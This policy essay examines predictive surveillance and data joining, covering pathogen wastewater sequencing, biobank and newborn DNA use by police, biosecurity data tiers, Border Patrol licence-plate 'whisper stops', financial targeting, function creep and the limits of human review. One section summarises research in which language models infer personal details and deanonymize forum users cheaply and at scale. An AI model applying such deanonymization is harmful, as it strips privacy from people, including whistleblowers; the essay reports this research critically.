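CASPER, a wastewater sequencing network in the United States, was processing samples from twenty cities by the end of October 2025, according to *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, a page by SecureBio, one of the groups that run it. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) reports that the network has released data from 1,206 samples, collected at 27 sites over two years. Because there are so few sites, a virus could spread widely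 in another part of the country before the network detected it.

Each new site covers a population that the others miss, so adding sites would help more than adding a tenth government database helps a system that scores people. Hospital records could also help by showing whether an unfamiliar sequence coincides with an unusual illness, though a weekly count of patients with certain symptoms would often be enough.

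Sewage data isn't always anonymous. *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* (Kohle, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) lists as an advantage that researchers don't need ethical approval to sample sewage. That seems reasonable for the sewage plant in the study, which serves 36,000 people, but much less so for the drain of a single hostel or prison wing. Sewage also contains human DNA, and laboratories should discard any human DNA sequences they find.

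### Forecasting armed conflict

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, has subjected such forecasts to an unusually open test. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes 24 entries from 13 teams, each giving a range of possible death counts with probabilities instead of a single number. The organizers planned to score the entries against simple benchmark models. The teams forecast deaths in each country for every month from July 2024 to June 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries. Systems for finding plotters have lacked this kind of test, in which nobody can adjust a model to fit the outcomes.

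VIEWS can overpredict. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares its forecasts for the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023 with those of ShapeFinder, a rival model that looks for similar patterns in past conflicts. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 of the map's squares, and ShapeFinder predicted this in eight. Seven squares had that many deaths, so at most 37% of the squares that VIEWS picked were right. This is one example from a paper that promotes the rival model, and the totals don't show whether ShapeFinder picked the right squares. But the VIEWS forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths, so it probably added little to what an aid agency already knew.

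Newspaper text can help predict conflict where past violence gives no warning. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh built a separate system that predicts conflict from the topics of 4.1 million newspaper articles. Where there has been recent fighting, a count of past deaths already predicts further fighting fairly well. The news was useful mainly for what they call the hard problem, predicting an outbreak in a country that has been at peace. Such outbreaks are rare, so false alarms are common even with the news data. Mueller and Rauh argue that the forecasts can still be worth acting on because a war does so much more harm than an unnecessary intervention. That argument is more convincing for sending a mediator than for sending troops.

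### When the data come from research participants

Biobanks and cohort studies contain information that governments rarely have, including DNA, medical histories and answers to personal questions. But it isn't clear that this information would help predict attacks. In the British study described earlier, genetic data predicted education no better than short essays did, and there is little reason to expect genetic data to do better with terrorism. DNA is much more useful for identifying someone whose sample investigators already have. That is a subject-based search, although it may require comparing the sample with everybody's DNA.

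People who join a study usually agree to health research by approved scientists, under a promise of confidentiality. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers, says it will give police access only under a court order and will resist such requests vigorously. Police use goes beyond consent to health research. Because relatives share DNA, a volunteer's sample may also help investigators identify a family member who never consented, and help convict them. Purpose limitation, the legal rule against such changes of use, has exceptions that often cover policing.

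Newborn screening shows that a sample collected for one purpose can later be used for a very different one. American hospitals take a few drops of blood from almost every baby to test for rare diseases, and some states keep the leftover spots for years. According to a lawsuit that New Jersey's public defender brought in 2022, police in the state subpoenaed the blood spot of a child born in 2012 and used it to link the child's father to a sexual assault committed in 1996. The result may have been just, but the parents had no practical way to foresee that their child's blood would be used this way.

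#### Does police use put people off?

There is some evidence that it does, most of it indirect. In 2009 parents sued Texas for keeping newborn blood spots for research without asking them. The state settled and agreed to destroy more than five million samples. The Texas Tribune then revealed that the state had given about 800 spots to a military laboratory for a forensic DNA database. Texas had already agreed to destroy the samples because it hadn't asked for consent, so the military use only added to the anger.

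In a case closer to policing, investigators used the genealogy site GEDmatch in 2018 to find the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer. In 2019 the site began to exclude users from police searches unless they opted in, and that November The New York Times reported that about 185,000 of 1.3 million users had opted in. Many people never change a default setting, so the rest did not necessarily object.

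Opinion surveys suggest that public support for police searches of genetic genealogy databases depends a lot on the crime. In *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* (2018), Christi Guerrini and colleagues found that about 80% of American respondents supported searches to solve violent crimes, but only 39% did for nonviolent ones. People who approve of such searches may still be unwilling to supply their own DNA.

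The best evidence of a change in behavior comes from health care. In 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. In *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that vaccination fell more after the disclosure in districts with stronger support for Islamist parties. A secret operation by a foreign spy agency is an extreme case, so a court order served on a biobank would presumably have a much smaller effect.

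A security agency that gains access to a biobank might make it less useful to its other users by discouraging people from taking part. Even a small drop in participation could harm research if the people who leave differ from those who stay. For example, if immigrants avoid a study because they fear deportation, scientists will have less data on their illnesses, and health forecasts based on the study will be less accurate for them.

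### Pathogen data that could help an attacker

Data about pathogens raise a different concern, because someone could use a small part of them to cause harm. Scientists have generally published such data openly, which helped them develop tests and vaccines. The recent worry is that an AI model trained on the data might help someone make a more dangerous virus. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a 2025 conference.

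In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level includes the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Controls on the other four apply to newly created data and become stricter as the risk rises. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their code to a secure facility and receive only checked results. A shorter version in the journal *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), says access should stay open in almost all fields and governments should regularly reassess the restrictions.

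The argument for controlling data as well as models is that even if a developer leaves risky data out of training, someone else can train the finished model on them if they are on the web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains. Bloomfield and colleagues cite early experiments in which models trained without certain virus data did worse on tasks related to those viruses. But they acknowledge that their levels are preliminary and would need revision if models turned out to learn the same things from less sensitive data.

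The restrictions could also slow the detection of outbreaks. Software that looks for viruses in sewage depends on a good library of virus genomes, and some of those genomes would fall under the controls. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (March 2026), considers how the levels might have worked in the first days of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This would help vaccine developers, but an early-warning system needs the data before anyone has recognized the outbreak. Giving such systems standing approval would probably solve most of the problem.

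Checking who uses the data would itself mean scoring people. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss tools including software that looks for unusual downloads and automatic risk scores based partly on how trusted a user is, and they acknowledge that both need low false positive rates. A RAND report, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, suggests pooling signals from AI developers, DNA manufacturers and suppliers, since someone who spreads their activity among them may look harmless to each. That would be a pattern-based search of scientists and the companies' customers, and because attackers are so rare, most of the people it flagged would probably be harmless. RAND also warns that states and other well-resourced groups could get around access controls.

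#### Where the proposals stand

The proposals differ in what they would control and why. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) to apply tiers to the AI tools instead of the data. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) covers human, crop, livestock and pathogen data. Judd says American data are too scattered and hard to combine, and sees managed access partly as a way to share more. Jaime Yassif of NTI says it is an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range.

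None of this is a working system yet. In February 2026 Jassi Pannu, who helped write the five-level proposal, told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers were guessing. In August, the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) still offered only recommendations on biological data governance and an appendix of legislative proposals.

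### The Genesis Mission

The US government is opening more of its scientific data to AI through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, as Lockwood quotes it, calls for a shared platform with computing power, AI models and "secure access to appropriate datasets", including proprietary ones. It also gave the Department of Energy 120 days to plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and companies, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

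By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission and committed over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of the work, such as designing materials, managing the electricity grid and analyzing data from space telescopes, is unrelated to predicting threats.

One project does fit the definition of a predictive security system. The CDC, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and three other agencies plan to combine genetic, clinical, environmental and publicly available data to detect unusual biological threats and trace their source. Detection could rely largely on sewage samples and aggregate counts, like the systems described above. Tracing is more likely to lead to particular laboratories or people, and clinical data come from patients, so the project will need rules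 on when analysts who detect a signal may identify individuals.

Other projects use data about research participants. The Department of Veterans Affairs will combine its health records with DNA data from the Million Veteran Program, a research biobank, and use the Energy Department's supercomputers to predict illness. The health department will provide secure access to long-running cohort studies for research on chronic disease. The announcement lists medical purposes for these data and no security uses. But the Energy Department also runs the country's nuclear weapons program, and its data team lists national security among its aims. Veterans would have good reason to ask for a written rule that keeps their DNA out of security work.

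The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, says the team is still setting up safeguards, including detailed access controls, audit records and a way to trace where data came from. These would help an overseer find out who used a dataset, but they don't determine which uses are acceptable.

The platform is also less complete than the announcements might suggest. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the department showed it in a recorded video at a summit in July and promised users a single login and access to datasets from the national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the department had chosen 297 projects for the first year by October 8, 2026. A year after the launch, staff had prepared hundreds of datasets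 for AI, but the mission's director said that a huge amount of work remained, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Congress hadn't yet passed the 2027 budget, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

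## What power does joined data give over people?

A predictive security system can give its operators a great deal of power over people even if it predicts badly. To stop a plot, an agency has to find a few dangerous people among millions, but to put pressure on someone it has already picked, it needs only information about that person and a lawful reason to act. Broad data access provides that information about everyone.

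### Finding threats and finding pretexts

Almost everybody has broken some rule, made a mistake on a form or done something that looks odd out of context, so the rarity of real threats doesn't protect someone whose name an official already has. As an invented example, suppose each of several independent datasets has a 5% chance of containing something an official could use against a given person. The chance of finding at least one such thing is about 23% with five datasets and about 92% with 50, even if those 50 are nearly useless for finding plotters.

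Traffic law gives American police a reason to stop almost any driver. The American Civil Liberties Union says that police stop more than 20 million people a year for alleged violations, and that state and local codes provide hundreds of reasons to do so. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, quotes a Texas sheriff's deputy, Joel Babb, who testified that his state's code offers thousands. Officers used to apply these rules mainly to whichever cars passed them. With joined data, an analyst hundreds of miles away can choose the driver first, and an officer can then follow the car until it breaks a rule.

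Cost used to limit how many people the police could watch. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014) that following a suspect with a covert team of cars cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on the car for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. Looking up one more car in a license-plate database probably costs even less, because the cameras photograph every passing car anyway. Unlike a surveillance team, the database can also show where a car was photographed before anyone suspected its driver.

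### What harmless facts reveal together

A few hundred photographs of a car on public roads can show where the driver sleeps, works and worships, and whose house they visit each week, even though a single photograph reveals very little. Cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, recorded one driver's location 475 times in four months, or about four times a day, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that represented him in an unsuccessful challenge to the system.

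In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, with the names removed. They found that four points, each giving a rough place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. An agency that knows where someone was at four different times, perhaps from card payments, could therefore find the rest of that person's movements in a supposedly anonymous file.

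A deputy looked up a car because it had California plates, and two databases gave him more than 50 records from several states. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that this warrantless search was unconstitutional, but acknowledged that nearly every other court had decided the other way, according to Mondaq's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated The Fourth Amendment*. The judge treated a month of sightings as different in kind from a single one. Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* reports that the deputy eventually found a substantial quantity of methamphetamine.

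Joined records can also mislead, because an operator may treat a gap in the data as a fact about the person. The ACLU article *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025 and told her that her travel patterns looked suspicious. He also thought she was lying when she said she had come from New Orleans, because his system had no sightings of her there. A pamphlet from a whiskey museum reassured him. This is her account alone, and it is unclear which system the officer was using, but the mistake is easy to make when cameras cover only some roads.

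### From a camera to a traffic stop

The US Border Patrol runs a program that searches nationwide for suspicious journeys. Tau and Burke worked out its details from interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents. The program began about ten years ago to catch people smuggling drugs or migrants across the border, and now monitors millions of drivers, including some around Chicago and Detroit.

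The agency has its own plate readers, some of which it hides in orange traffic barrels. It can also use the Drug Enforcement Administration's nationwide network, and since 2020 it has had permission to use readers from private companies. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 cameras in 22 states through the company Flock Safety, which says it has paused the arrangement. Local police buy more cameras with federal grants, and the Border Patrol connects these to its own computers.

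Software converts each photograph into a plate number and a location. From these records it works out a vehicle's usual movements, or "pattern of life", and flags unusual ones for an analyst. Drivers have attracted suspicion by taking back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines an unusual route. The ACLU of Maine traces the phrase "pattern of life" to the Iraq war, when American forces used aerial surveillance to look for people planting roadside bombs. It also points out that the method can't work at scale without watching everyone.

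Agents then ask local police to stop the car. Officers call this a "whisper stop" because they don't tell the driver about the tip and instead cite another reason, such as tinted windows or a dangling air freshener.

In February 2025 police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the Border Patrol's request, for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He was taking packages from immigrant families in South Carolina to the border. He agreed to a search, which turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the cash came from customers. Prosecutors didn't charge him, and they eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the truck. By then his employer had spent about $20,000 on lawyers.

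Alek Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, had driven from Houston to a town near the Mexican border and back in March 2022. Agents also knew that he had met a woman at a hotel. She was a business contact, and they were on their way to a customer. According to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, Babb received a tip about Schott in a WhatsApp group from a man he knew only as "Kiki". Babb told Schott that his truck had drifted over the line at the edge of the road, detained him for 76 minutes and searched the truck, but found nothing illegal.

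Schott sued, and in September 2026 a jury found that the stop had violated his rights, as Texas Public Radio's *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (2026) reports. He had asked for $76, a dollar for each minute. The verdict concerned how the county carried out the stop and search, and did not make plate readers unlawful, as STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver’s Rights* (2026) notes. Schott's lawyers say the county used the same practice on thousands of drivers over four years.

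#### Adding financial records

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol also has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyze people's finances and pass on names in much the same way. The article describes drivers whom the police did not suspect of any particular crime.

Most of the evidence comes from the case of Kyle Olson. The Montana Highway Patrol stopped him in May 2026 for an obstructed license plate. A Border Patrol agent had reviewed his criminal history and found what the agent called "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Officers found marijuana products in his vehicle, and prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit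 Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, he worked at a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking the products home to Wisconsin.

This search found what the analyst had predicted, unlike the searches of Schott's truck and Gutierrez Lugo's. On WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox agreed it was fair to say the method had worked, but said the wider program had also led police to search innocent people.

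Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, declined to say which financial records the teams use or whether they get warrants. The teams operate in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, around Spokane and Laredo, and CBP would not say whether there are more, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. The government does have financial records in bulk. *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement* (Caballero, 2026) describes a separate Treasury operation against money-transfer businesses near the border. It reports that the Treasury analyzed more than a million reports of large cash transactions and that the operation had produced six notices of investigation. No public information connects that operation to the Border Patrol's teams. It is also unclear whether the agency combines financial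 and plate data into one score or just uses traffic stops to follow up on both.

#### How often does a search find anything?

The public doesn't know how many drivers police stop after Border Patrol tips or how many of them have contraband, because the Border Patrol doesn't publish the figures. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector didn't know of any seizures based on plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These statements could all be honest, since the three men worked in different places and may have counted different things, but they are too inconsistent to give an estimate.

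Police in Westchester County, New York, caught a drug trafficker in 2022 with software that analyzed routes in a database of 1.6 billion license plate records, according to MotorBiscuit's *Police Already Use AI Looking for ‘Suspicious’ Drivers*. Like Olson's case, this one shows that suspicion based on a pattern can be correct, but not how often it is.

CBP says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and within the law. It also says disclosing its methods could compromise investigations and endanger agents. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the criteria secret, since smugglers who knew which routes looked suspicious would choose others. But the hit rate would be of little use to smugglers, so the argument for withholding it is weak.

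The secrecy makes mistakes hard to discover. Babb testified that he referred to tips in his reports only as "prior knowledge", and former officials say that the Border Patrol has proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its hidden readers. The public is least likely to hear about searches that find nothing. There is usually no court case in which a lawyer may ask why the police chose that car, and the driver usually has no reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved.

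### What language models change

Ordinary software can search structured records such as plate numbers and bank transfers, but people reveal much more about themselves in prose, which investigators had to read themselves until recently. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer details such as the writer's location, income and sex from Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and they estimated that using the model cost about a hundredth as much as using a human investigator.

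Later research went beyond guessing details about people to identifying them. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested a language model with internet access on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It correctly identified about two-thirds of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In other tests, the researchers matched pseudonymous accounts across two sets of profiles. At best, they found 68% of the true matches with 90% precision, while the best older method found almost none at that precision.

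The results probably overstate the danger to people who are careful. To check the answers, the researchers needed users whose real names they could find, and many of these users had linked their accounts to public profiles. The researchers removed the links before the test, but people who have been open about their identity are likely to leave more clues than a whistleblower. The errors also matter, because an agency that ran the first test on a million accounts at the same rates would attribute about 74,000 of them to the wrong person. It would name about 670,000 people correctly, at a cost of at most $4 million.

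Two files no longer need to share a number, or even a name, to be linked. A forum account where someone discusses their illness or politics could be linked to the file that holds their address and car. Language models may also make the joined file easier to search. Stanley cites *Wired*'s reporting that some police forces already use a new AI system from Flock, which can answer open-ended queries about license plate data, arrest records, case files and information from data brokers.

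### How a system acquires new uses

Function creep is the gradual use of a system or dataset for purposes beyond the one that justified it. It can happen without any hidden plan, because later uses are easier to justify than the first. The first purpose must be worth the cost of buying cameras, joining records and hiring analysts. Once that is done, a second purpose requires little more than a query, so even a small benefit seems worth having. The officials who propose it can point to that benefit, while the loss of privacy is spread over millions of people who may never learn of the change.

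The Border Patrol's program has changed in several of these ways. A 2017 policy document said the agency might hide plate readers for a set period during an investigation and remove them afterward, but some have since become permanent. The agency's task was to guard the border, but it has also helped catch a man in Montana who was traveling with marijuana from California to Wisconsin.

Officials usually defend access to records of money transfers between the United States and Mexico as a way to fight money laundering and human trafficking. But court records from Hawaii show that ICE used them to find immigrants to deport, including a man whom prosecutors had not charged with either crime, according to The Intercept (2025). Individual employees can misuse databases too, as some police officers have done by using license plate readers to stalk former partners.

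Some function creep is welcome. Few people would object if police used a system for finding stolen cars to find a kidnapped child. Function creep also isn't inevitable, since Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness after a public outcry. But Congress could do that because it knew what the program was for, and a new use of an existing database is much harder to notice than a new program.

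### Do people behave differently when someone may be watching?

Surveillance can affect people whom no official stops. Senator Ed Markey wrote to CBP that its license plate readers "chill" lawful expression and assembly, according to *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (Tau and Burke, 2025). He offered no measurements, and drivers' behavior would be hard to measure, but there is some evidence of this effect from other kinds of surveillance.

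In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles using a list of keywords that DHS monitored on social media. Views had been rising until June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Views then dropped immediately by about 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and trended downward afterward. Articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same change.

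The timing and the comparison articles make fear of surveillance a plausible explanation, but page views can't show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before the leaks, and fading interest in it may have contributed to the drop. Some readers may also have found the same information elsewhere.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, examines the longer-lasting effects of spying by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Informers made up roughly 0.1% of the population in some counties and 1% in others, partly because the Stasi's regional offices recruited at different rates. Neighboring counties on either side of a regional border could therefore be otherwise similar but have different numbers of informers. The researchers compared such counties using surveys from after reunification.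 Where there had been more informers, people trusted others and public institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed.

The border comparison is a strong design, although regions may also have differed in other policies. It is less clear how far the result applies to databases. Stasi informers were friends, colleagues and neighbors, and their reports could end a career or lead to prison. The loss of trust may come more from that betrayal and punishment than from the government's knowledge, and a highway camera gives people no reason to distrust their neighbors.

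People can also react only to surveillance they know about or suspect. The Border Patrol's program may have changed hardly anyone's behavior until the Associated Press revealed it. Since then, it may have worried people whose cars it never flagged.

### The case for accepting such power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the strongest argument for much wider surveillance. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far, no invention has made it easy for a few individuals to destroy civilization. Nuclear weapons, for instance, require rare materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home from ordinary materials.

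A few people would presumably have used it, whatever the punishment. Governments could survive it only by stopping nearly every attempt in advance, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device that constantly records video and sound, software looks for signs of danger, and officers review whatever it flags. He doesn't recommend building this, but he argues that if such an invention is possible, a world without very effective preventive policing will probably not survive it, so the ability to create such a system could be valuable.

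The argument works only if the system catches nearly every attempt. Suppose one person in 100 million would try to use the weapon each year. With eight billion people, that is 80 attempts a year, or 8,000 a century. A system that stopped 99% of them would still let through 80 a century. To let through only one, it could miss no more than one attempt in 8,000. None of the systems that score people in advance has been shown to come close to that. Bostrom's device has a better chance because it could detect someone assembling the weapon, which is much stronger evidence than an unusual route or bank transfer. His argument therefore supports watching for the act itself much more than predicting from records who will commit it.

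The people who run the system could abuse it, a danger that Bostrom acknowledges. Data that let a ruler detect every bomb plot would also expose every attempt to organize an opposition party. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. China already lacked competitive national elections, so the study is better evidence that surveillance helps an authoritarian government keep control than that it would make a democracy authoritarian.

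Entrenchment is a more serious objection, because abuse that lasts a few years does much less harm than abuse that nobody can end. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian states changed largely because new leaders lost faith in the system, and that better technology might help future regimes prevent this. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Little evidence supports that number, but the mechanism is plausible, because the people who would have to dismantle a surveillance system are the ones it can be used to watch most closely.

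If a weapon like the one Bostrom imagines became available, these objections might not be enough, since a bad government is usually better than the end of civilization. The answer depends on how likely such a weapon is and whether narrower measures, such as controlling the materials, could contain it. Without evidence on those questions, his argument gives little support to monitoring everyone's travel to catch smugglers. Function creep also makes it hard to rely on a government's promise to build the system now but use it only in an emergency.

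### Would better data mean fewer needless searches?

A more modest defense of joined data is that police will search people anyway, and better information would help them leave harmless people alone. There is some good evidence that it could. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff analyzed stops in New York City in which officers suspected that someone had a weapon. In more than 40% of these stops, the chance of finding one was below 1%. Using a statistical model, they found that the police could have recovered most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance of finding one.

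The model used facts that officers had recorded about each stop, such as the place and the reason for suspicion. It didn't need bank records or travel histories. It could rank only people whom the police had already stopped, and the estimated reduction in needless stops depended on officers no longer making the other 94% of stops.

The claim depends on that assumption. If officers make *S* searches and find something in a share *h* of them, *S*(1 − *h*) searches are needless. Suppose they search 1,000 cars and find contraband in 10%, so 900 searches are needless. Better data then raises that share to 20%. If they now search 500 cars, they find contraband in 100, as before, with 400 needless searches. But if the new tips lead them to search 3,000 cars, 2,400 searches are needless. At these rates, needless searches fall only if total searches rise by less than 12.5%. Joined data makes it easier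 to find someone to search, so a larger rise is quite possible.

A randomized trial could settle the question for a program like the Border Patrol's. Analysts would choose cars as usual, but a computer would randomly select the counties or weeks in which police received the tips. Tips about urgent threats would always go through. Outsiders would compare total fruitless searches, including those that began without a tip, and the amount and kind of contraband found. If the tips raised the hit rate and reduced fruitless searches, the claim would be right for those roads. If both rose, police would be catching more smugglers by searching more innocent drivers.

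Even a simple count of past tips and their results would improve on the former officials' recollections. The count would require the agency and local police to keep proper records, but some of the tips went through WhatsApp. Babb deleted the group's messages from his phone, and someone in a later chat had set its messages to disappear automatically.

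## Can overseers keep up with a system that sees more?

An overseer ought to be able to look up information such as the results of the Border Patrol's tips. Whether the overseer is a court, an inspector general, an independent board or a committee of legislators, its job is much the same. It has to find out who searched which data, for what purpose, with what result, and how often the result was wrong.

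### Why each answer gets harder

An agency can easily record who searched its database when its own staff log in. Once several agencies and contractors share access, the name in the log may belong to an analyst who was working for someone else. A log of the Border Patrol's searches, for instance, wouldn't show which sheriff's deputy got the tip over WhatsApp.

The law often allows a search for one purpose and forbids it for another, and the rules differ between sources. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the NSA to surveil chosen foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which also brings in messages from Americans in contact with them. The FBI keeps most of its share of this data in a system that also holds data it collected under individual court orders, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s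 Querying Practices* (2025). Agents may search the court-ordered data for evidence of an ordinary crime without a lawyer's approval, but with few exceptions they may not do so in the Section 702 data. One menu choice can therefore determine whether an agent's search for a name is lawful.

Data that agencies buy falls under another set of rules, because they would need a warrant to demand some of the same information from a company, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). An auditor examining a dossier drawn from ten sources may have to work out which of ten sets of rules applies to each line.

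Scores are harder to check than search results. To find out why a system gave someone 83 out of 100, an auditor needs the data and the version of the model that the system was using when it produced the score. Agencies overwrite old records and suppliers update their models, so the auditor can check the score only if somebody saved both the data and the model. If the supplier treats the model as a trade secret, the auditor also needs the supplier's cooperation or a court order.

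The outcome of a flag is usually recorded in another agency's files, such as a police report or a court record. Secrecy can keep overseers from matching a flag to its outcome, since reports like Babb's hide where a tip came from.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The imaginary system that searched 100 million people for 1,000 plotters produced 100,899 flags. If a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year and spends 30 minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 28 reviewer-years. Half an hour may be enough to compare a name and birth date with a watchlist, but not to go through someone's travel, bank and phone records and look for an innocent explanation. At four hours per flag, checking them all takes about 224 reviewer-years.

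Adding data sources tends to increase the time overseers spend on each flag, because each flag comes with more records to read. If a new source doubles the reading time per flag, the number of flags has to fall by half to keep the workload the same.

An overseer can check a random sample of flags instead of repeating all this work. Reviewing 1,000 flags at four hours each takes about 2.2 reviewer-years and gives the share of wrong flags to within about three percentage points, whether the system produced 100,000 flags or ten million. But sampling is a poor way to find rare abuse. If officials ran ten of 100,000 searches to spy on former partners, a sample of 1,000 would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Sampling also isn't a practical way to count missed threats, because the system in the example misses only 100 plotters among the nearly 100 million people it doesn't flag.

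Software can help auditors by picking out odd searches, such as an officer looking up a neighbor, but it also helps the people they audit. Police departments increasingly use AI to sort through body camera footage, jail calls and case files, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Police Use of Artificial Intelligence Grows as Rules Lag Behind*. If each analyst can run many more searches but each audit still takes a person several hours, the share of searches that anyone checks will shrink.

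### Does human review catch the mistakes?

Governments often promise that a person will check every flag, and the Court of Justice made this a condition of European passenger screening. The check is much less useful if the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain important events, compared with only 59% for students whose aid failed to flag those events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they knew the instruments were always right.

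Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a system's wrong suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

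If nearly all flags are wrong, reviewers may dismiss a real threat. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the worked example, about 0.9% of the people flagged are real plotters. If reviewers also missed 30%, they would clear 270 of the 900 plotters the system had correctly flagged.

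Reviewers may also follow an algorithm's advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made an imaginary decision about teachers' jobs, using a performance prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, which counts against automation bias in decisions of this kind. But in the experiment with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

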